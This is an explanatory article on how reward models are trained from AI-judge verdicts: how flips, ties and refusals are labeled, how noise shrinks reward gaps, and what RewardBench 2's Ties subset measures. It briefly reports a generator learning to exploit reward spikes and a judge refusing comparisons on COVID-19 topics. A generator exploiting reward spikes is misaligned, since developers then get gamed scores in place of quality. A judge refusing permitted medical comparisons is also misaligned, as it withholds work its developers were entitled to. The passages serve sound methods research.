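A developer could also reward the judge for reporting an honest probability. Under the quadratic rule described earlier for exams, a judge that reports 50% earns 0.75 whichever response is better. A judge that follows an irrelevant cue with complete confidence earns either 1 or 0, averaging 0.5. Reporting 50% in both orders is consistent, and it still shows that the judge can't tell the responses apart.

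## How flips, ties and missing verdicts shape a reward model

Few judges report a 50% probability when they can't tell which response is better. Most return a winner, a tie or nothing, and a developer training a reward model has to turn each of these into a training example or leave it out. This choice affects a lot of data, because preference data is noisy and often comes from AI judges, as *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) notes. Mistakes also spread, because the reward model later scores responses unlike any the judge compared.

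### The Bradley–Terry loss

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the usual design. The developer takes a language model and adds a small layer that outputs one number, the reward, for a prompt and a response. Training then uses the same Bradley–Terry model that evaluators use to rank AI systems. If Δ is the reward for response A minus the reward for response B, the model gives A a probability of σ(Δ) of being preferred. When the label says that A won, the loss is:

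Loss = −log σ(Δ)

A gap of 0 means a 50% chance and a loss of 0.69, while a gap of 2.2 means a 90% chance and a loss of 0.11. Training adjusts the rewards to lower the loss, pushing on the gap with a strength of 1 − σ(Δ), the negative of the gradient. This push is 0.5 at a gap of 0 but only 0.1 at a gap of 2.2, so a confident correct prediction changes the rewards little.

If response A beats response B every time, the training push on Δ, the gap between their rewards, never reaches zero, so the gap keeps growing. If A wins only a share q of the time, the average push is q − σ(Δ), and the gap settles at log[q/(1 − q)].

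Preference probabilities depend only on the differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves them unchanged. It also warns that the comparisons don't determine the reward outside the range of the data.

### One flipped pair under each treatment

Suppose the judge picks A when A is first and B when B is first. The reward model currently has a gap of 1 in A's favor, which is a 73% chance. The next table shows how each treatment of the flip would move that gap:

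| Treatment | Push on the gap | Push when Δ = 1 | Where the gap settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the pair | 0 | 0 | Anywhere |
| Label it one half | ½ − σ(Δ) | −0.23 | 0 |
| Use one order's verdict, A | 1 − σ(Δ) | +0.27 | Keeps growing in A's favor |
| Use one order's verdict, B | −σ(Δ) | −0.73 | Keeps growing in B's favor |
| Record a tie, Rao–Kupper with ν = 3 | σ(log ν − Δ) − σ(log ν + Δ) | −0.37 | 0 |
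| Record a tie, Davidson with ν = 1 | σ(−Δ/2) − ½ | −0.12 | 0 |

Dropping the pair leaves the difference between the rewards for A and B to be set by the other training pairs, so it doesn't teach the reward model that A and B are equally good.

Using the verdict from one randomly chosen order gives an average push of (0.27 − 0.73)/2, or −0.23, the same as labeling the pair one half. Over many similar pairs, the reward model therefore learns the same gap either way, although the single verdicts are noisier. But each pair's label is fixed, so a reward model that trains on the pair repeatedly may memorize the label. The order also has to be random. If a developer always puts a new model's responses second and the judge favors the first slot, the reward model will learn to give lower scores to whatever is distinctive about the new model's writing.

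The two tie models treat a tie much like the half label does. In Rao and Kupper's model, the probability of a tie is proportional to the product of the two win probabilities, so with ν fixed, a tie has the same gradient as one win for A plus one win for B. In Davidson's model, it has half that gradient. In both models, recording a flip as a tie or as a win for each response pulls the reward gap toward zero.

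The tie models increase the effect of a clear win. At a gap of 1, a win for A pushes the gap up by 0.52 under Rao–Kupper and 0.38 under Davidson, compared with 0.27 under Bradley–Terry. This is because a win is evidence of a larger difference when the model gives ties some probability.

### Random errors shrink the gap

Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time, but the recorded label is the wrong way round in 20% of cases. A then wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the labels, and the fitted gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05. The same error rate affects large gaps more than small ones:

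| True preference for A | Share of labels for A | True gap | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79.4% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

With 20% of labels reversed, the fitted reward gap between two responses can't exceed log 4, or about 1.39, however obvious the difference in quality. The better response still gets the higher reward, so random errors don't change a ranking if there is enough data. But they make an excellent response look only slightly better than a good one. A developer who knows the error rate can undo this with the correction used earlier for win rates. For example, an observed win rate of 0.74 becomes (0.74 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.90.

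Errors that depend on the content are worse than random ones, because the reward model can learn them. If a judge reverses its verdict only when the better response is short, the reward model will learn to prefer longer responses.

### Ties depend on the judge's threshold

In the earlier example, more cautious instructions doubled the judge's tie threshold and raised its ties from 30% to 56% of pairs, although it detected the same differences as before. An ideal training method would produce the same reward gap from both sets of verdicts.

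| Treatment of ties | Fitted gap, original threshold | Fitted gap, doubled threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.92 | 1.18 |
| Label them one half | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Rao–Kupper, with ν fitted | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Davidson, with ν fitted | 0.92 | 1.18 |

If the judge had to choose every time, the gap would be 0.68 under either threshold. Rao–Kupper comes closest, partly because it assumes the judge has a threshold, as this invented judge does. Fitting ν matters because a developer who fixes it in advance and then changes the judge's instructions will get different rewards from the same perceptions.

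Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, derive the difference between the half-label and Rao–Kupper rows. They assume that people's preferences follow the Rao–Kupper model, but that people who see a tie must pick a winner at random. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on those choices learns reward gaps that are too small by up to log[(1 + ν²)/(2ν)], which is 0.22 when ν is 2 and 0.96 when ν is 5. This bias never changes which response gets the higher reward.

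### Early experiments with ties

Liu, Ge and Zhu first tested this on simulated labels with a known reward. The Bradley–Terry model's error in the gap was larger than the tie model's by 0.02 on average when ν was 2 and by 0.035 when ν was 10, so the tie model's benefit was small even on data built to fit the theory.

Their other tests used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO treats a response's reward as β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model. Correcting for the bias with ν set to 5 raised a very small model's accuracy on held-out preferences from 53.3% to 60.4%. Excluding ties and refusals, a larger model trained with the correction won 55.8% of comparisons against ordinary DPO when Llama 3 70B judged and 53.7% when Qwen2 72B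 did.

The same researchers wanted human labels with ties but couldn't afford them, so they asked the two judges which pairs in an existing dataset of over 160,000 were equally good. Llama marked 847 pairs as ties and Qwen marked 3,553. With so few ties, they had to raise the share artificially to see any effect. The tie model's advantage over ordinary DPO grew with that share and was largest when every training pair was a tie. That extreme case is weak evidence of what a model can learn from ties, because the tie model then learns mainly to keep its gaps near zero, while ordinary DPO does badly because it has to learn from near-arbitrary winners.

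Chen and colleagues give clearer evidence of what happens when a developer drops ties. They sampled 32 translations of each Chinese sentence and scored them with an automatic metric. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair, giving about 16,000 of each. They then trained with DPO and measured the reward gaps on new pairs. The table shows the average gap and its standard deviation, with β at 0.1:

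| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, tied pairs dropped | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, slightly higher-scoring translation labeled the winner | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper version | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| Davidson version | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

The average gap on tied pairs is close to zero in every row, but when ties were dropped, the gap on a typical tied pair was so large that the model gave almost every one a preference probability near 0 or 1. This is the unconstrained gap from the first row of the flip table.

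DPO without ties produced good translations, and adding tied pairs lowered their quality, which supports the common practice of discarding ties. Chen and colleagues quote Meta's account of training Llama 3, which describes discarding pairs with similar responses. The two tie models matched the quality of DPO without ties, and their main advantage was that they moved less far from the starting model. The results followed the same pattern on summarization, where about one pair in seven was a tie. These ties came from small differences in a metric, so a judge's declared ties might behave differently.

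### Results since 2025

Newer work has mostly tested ties outside text. *RENEW* (2026) trains world models, which predict what will happen in an environment, using preferences between pairs of predictions. It compares dropping ties with labeling them one half. In three puzzle environments, with 10,000 labels and five runs per setting, neither treatment was consistently better. On the puzzle game Sokoban, including ties lowered a baseline method's error from 0.115 to 0.086 but raised the error of RENEW's own method from 0.078 to 0.085, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. These ties were determined by an exact calculation, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of a judge with an odd threshold for calling ties.

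Researchers who train video generators have a different reason to keep ties. *SoliReward* (2025) argues that training on wins and losses alone keeps widening the reward gap between winners and losers, which creates reward spikes that the generator learns to exploit. It therefore adds ties between videos that both passed the same quality check. It also warns that false ties make the reward model worse at telling videos apart, so a judge that calls ties as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro did on pairs of advertisements would be a risky source of these labels. *Reward Lightning* (2026) reports that an ordinary Bradley–Terry model often gives tied videos a sizeable reward gap, and that a tie model with its tie parameter set to 5 brings those gaps close to zero.

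*EditReward* (2025), which scores edited images, assumes that two images can tie because one follows the instruction better and the other looks better. It turns such a tie into two training examples, one with each image as the winner, and reports smoother training and steadier gains. If the reward model outputs only one overall score, the two examples together have the same gradient as one example with a label of 0.5 and twice the weight. The model can learn which image is better on each quality only if it scores the qualities separately.

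Some datasets also record how strongly people prefer the winner. One common method turns each level of preference into a soft label, such as 0.95 for "significantly better" and 0.65 for "negligibly better". Under the Bradley–Terry loss, these labels set target reward gaps of 2.94 and 0.62 between the two responses. A developer with access to a judge's token probabilities could average its preference over both orders and use the result as a soft label.

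Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that developers choose such numbers by intuition. They instead learn the cut-offs between levels along with the rewards. Seven levels need six cut-offs, and a reward gap that falls between the middle two means "about equal". This extends the tie threshold to strengths of preference. They trained three base models on two datasets of human labels and tested them on two benchmarks. Their best version beat all three older methods in 7 of 12 comparisons, a modest advantage over the best older method in each.

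They also report that, compared with ordinary Bradley–Terry training, this method reduced the number of errors from 433 to 282 and the average gap on pairs the reward model got wrong from 3.83 to 0.50. The drop in errors is the stronger evidence, because reward models can use different scales and this method penalizes large cut-offs, which tends to keep all the gaps small. In noise tests, moving every label by one level or replacing a quarter of the labels at random barely affected accuracy.

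The middle level in Afsharrad and colleagues' data covers both "about equal" and "unsure which is better", so it merges ties with abstentions. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that outputs a probability for each possible rating instead of a single reward. Such a model could in principle distinguish a pair of clearly average responses from a pair it can't assess.

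### What a consistency filter keeps

Many developers avoid these choices by keeping only the pairs on which the judge picks the same response in both orders. In the logistic model used earlier for position effects, this filter removes the effect of the judge's position preference, β. The judge's log-odds for A are γx + β in one order and γx − β in the other, and among the pairs it judges consistently, the log-odds are the sum of these, 2γx. The filter therefore also doubles every reward gap. If a judge is right 80% of the time in either order, the reward model would learn a gap of 1.39 without the filter and 2.77 with it. Doubling every gap changes no ranking, and a developer can offset it in later training.

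The filter also changes which prompts the reward model learns from. Suppose a developer has 500 factual questions, on which the judge flips 7% of the time, and 500 creative-writing prompts, on which it flips 56% of the time. The filter keeps 465 factual pairs and 220 creative ones, so creative writing falls from half of the data to 32%. Giving each remaining creative pair about twice the weight restores the balance, but it can't bring back the closest creative pairs, which were the most likely to flip. The reward model will have to extrapolate to those, as the translation model did to its tied pairs.

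The filter can't remove a shallow cue, such as length, that the judge applies consistently. For example, suppose the judge identifies the better response in 60 of 100 pairs and detects no difference in the other 40, and length is unrelated to quality across all 100.

| On the 40 close pairs, the judge | Pairs kept | Longer response wins |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses afresh each time | 80 | 40 (50%) |
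| Always picks the longer response | 100 | 70 (70%) |

The filter discards half of the guesses, and the ones it keeps show no preference for length. It also keeps every verdict based on length. A reward model given only which response was longer would learn a gap of 0.85 in favor of the longer one. A real reward model also has information about quality, but on the close pairs only length predicts the label, so the model is likely to learn to use it. Training a judge to be consistent can therefore harm the reward model even if the judge's accuracy stays the same. Before training the reward model, a developer should check how often the longer response wins among the kept pairs and compare that rate with the rate in a sample of human labels.

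Reward models also pick up preferences from their base models and training data. *RewardBench 2* had reward models score responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. The reward models tended to rank responses from their own base model's family higher than other reward models did. Reward models trained on GPT-4o-labeled preference data for the Tulu family of models also favored Tulu's responses more than reward models trained on another dataset did.

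### Refusals and abstentions

Missing verdicts also cluster by topic. For instance, one Claude Sonnet judge refused comparisons about COVID-19, and dropping those would leave a reward model with less evidence about medical text than its developer thinks.

Labeling a refusal one half, as if it were a tie, can badly mislead a reward model. Suppose a judge refuses to compare two responses to a request for dangerous instructions, where one response declines and the other complies. A label of one half would train the reward model to treat them as equally good. Labeling an abstention one half can also erase a score gap that the model had correctly learned from other pairs. It is safer to send missing verdicts to another judge or a person and to count any that remain by topic.

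### RewardBench 2's test of equally good answers

A benchmark in which every pair has one better response can't show whether a reward model gives different scores to equally good responses. The Ties subset of *RewardBench 2* tests this with 102 prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", that have several correct answers. The RewardBench leaderboard gives this subset the same weight as each of five others, including mathematics and safety.

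The Ties score combines two tests. The first is whether every correct answer gets a higher reward than every incorrect one. The second is whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. Suppose a reward model scores the correct answers red, green and blue at 3.0, 2.6 and 2.4, and the incorrect answer brown at 1.0. Blue scores 1.4 higher than brown, and the correct answers differ by at most 0.6, so the model passes both tests. If red scored 5.0 instead, the correct answers would differ by up to 2.6, and the model would pass only the first test.

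The second test matters because reinforcement learning amplifies small differences in reward. Developers usually add a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. Ideally, training then makes each response's probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(reward/β). If red and blue start out equally likely, a reward gap of δ makes red e^(δ/β) times as likely as blue. With β at 0.05, red becomes 2.7 times as likely if the gap is 0.05 and 55 times as likely if the gap is 0.2. With the larger gap, the trained model would answer "red" almost every time, even though other answers are equally good.

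Passing the Ties test doesn't prevent this. The model that passed had a gap of 0.6 between red and blue, which at the same β would make red about 160,000 times as likely. Training usually stops well before that limit, but the test still has a weakness. It compares one gap with another, so multiplying all the rewards by ten wouldn't change whether a model passes, but would make the trained model's answers much less varied. A developer who cares about diversity should therefore check the size of the gaps between correct answers relative to β, as well as the score.

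### From benchmark score to trained model

The benchmark's overall score predicts how well a reward model performs in some uses. *RewardBench 2* had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers written by the same language model, on tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction-following. The models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the accuracy of the answers they chose. The correlation was lower for scores on the Ties subset, as expected, since the tests don't reward a variety of correct answers.

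LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* ranks reward models by several measures and compares each ranking with people's votes on the resulting DPO-trained language models. On questions with checkable answers, plain accuracy was among the measures that best matched the human ranking.

The link is weaker for reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* reports training the same starting model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, separately with each of 17 reward models. Nine reward models with benchmark scores from about 50 to 69 produced trained models that scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Three reward models built on Llama 8B Instruct had higher benchmark scores, from 69 to 73, but the models trained with them scored only 54.5 to 56.4. This is probably because those three reward models weren't built from the language model being trained or from a later version of it.

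Very bad labels did damage the result. The team deliberately trained three more reward models on data with reversed preferences. These scored 42, 22 and 6 on the benchmark, where random choice would score about 25 on most subsets. The language models trained with them averaged 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0, respectively. The worst reward model had learned to prefer bad responses and left its language model much worse than it was at the start.

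The Ties score showed no such link with task performance. Three of the successful reward models used the same data and base model but different training settings:

| Learning rate and passes through the data | Ties score | Trained model's average on nine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001, three passes | 50.2 | 59.6 |
| 0.00002, one pass | 40.3 | 60.7 |
| 0.00002, three passes | 31.1 | 60.2 |

The language model trained with the reward model that did worst on Ties performed as well as the others on the nine tasks. But those tasks measure the quality of a model's answers, not their variety, so they can't detect the harm that the Ties subset is meant to predict. A direct test would ask each trained model the same open question a hundred times and count the different correct answers.
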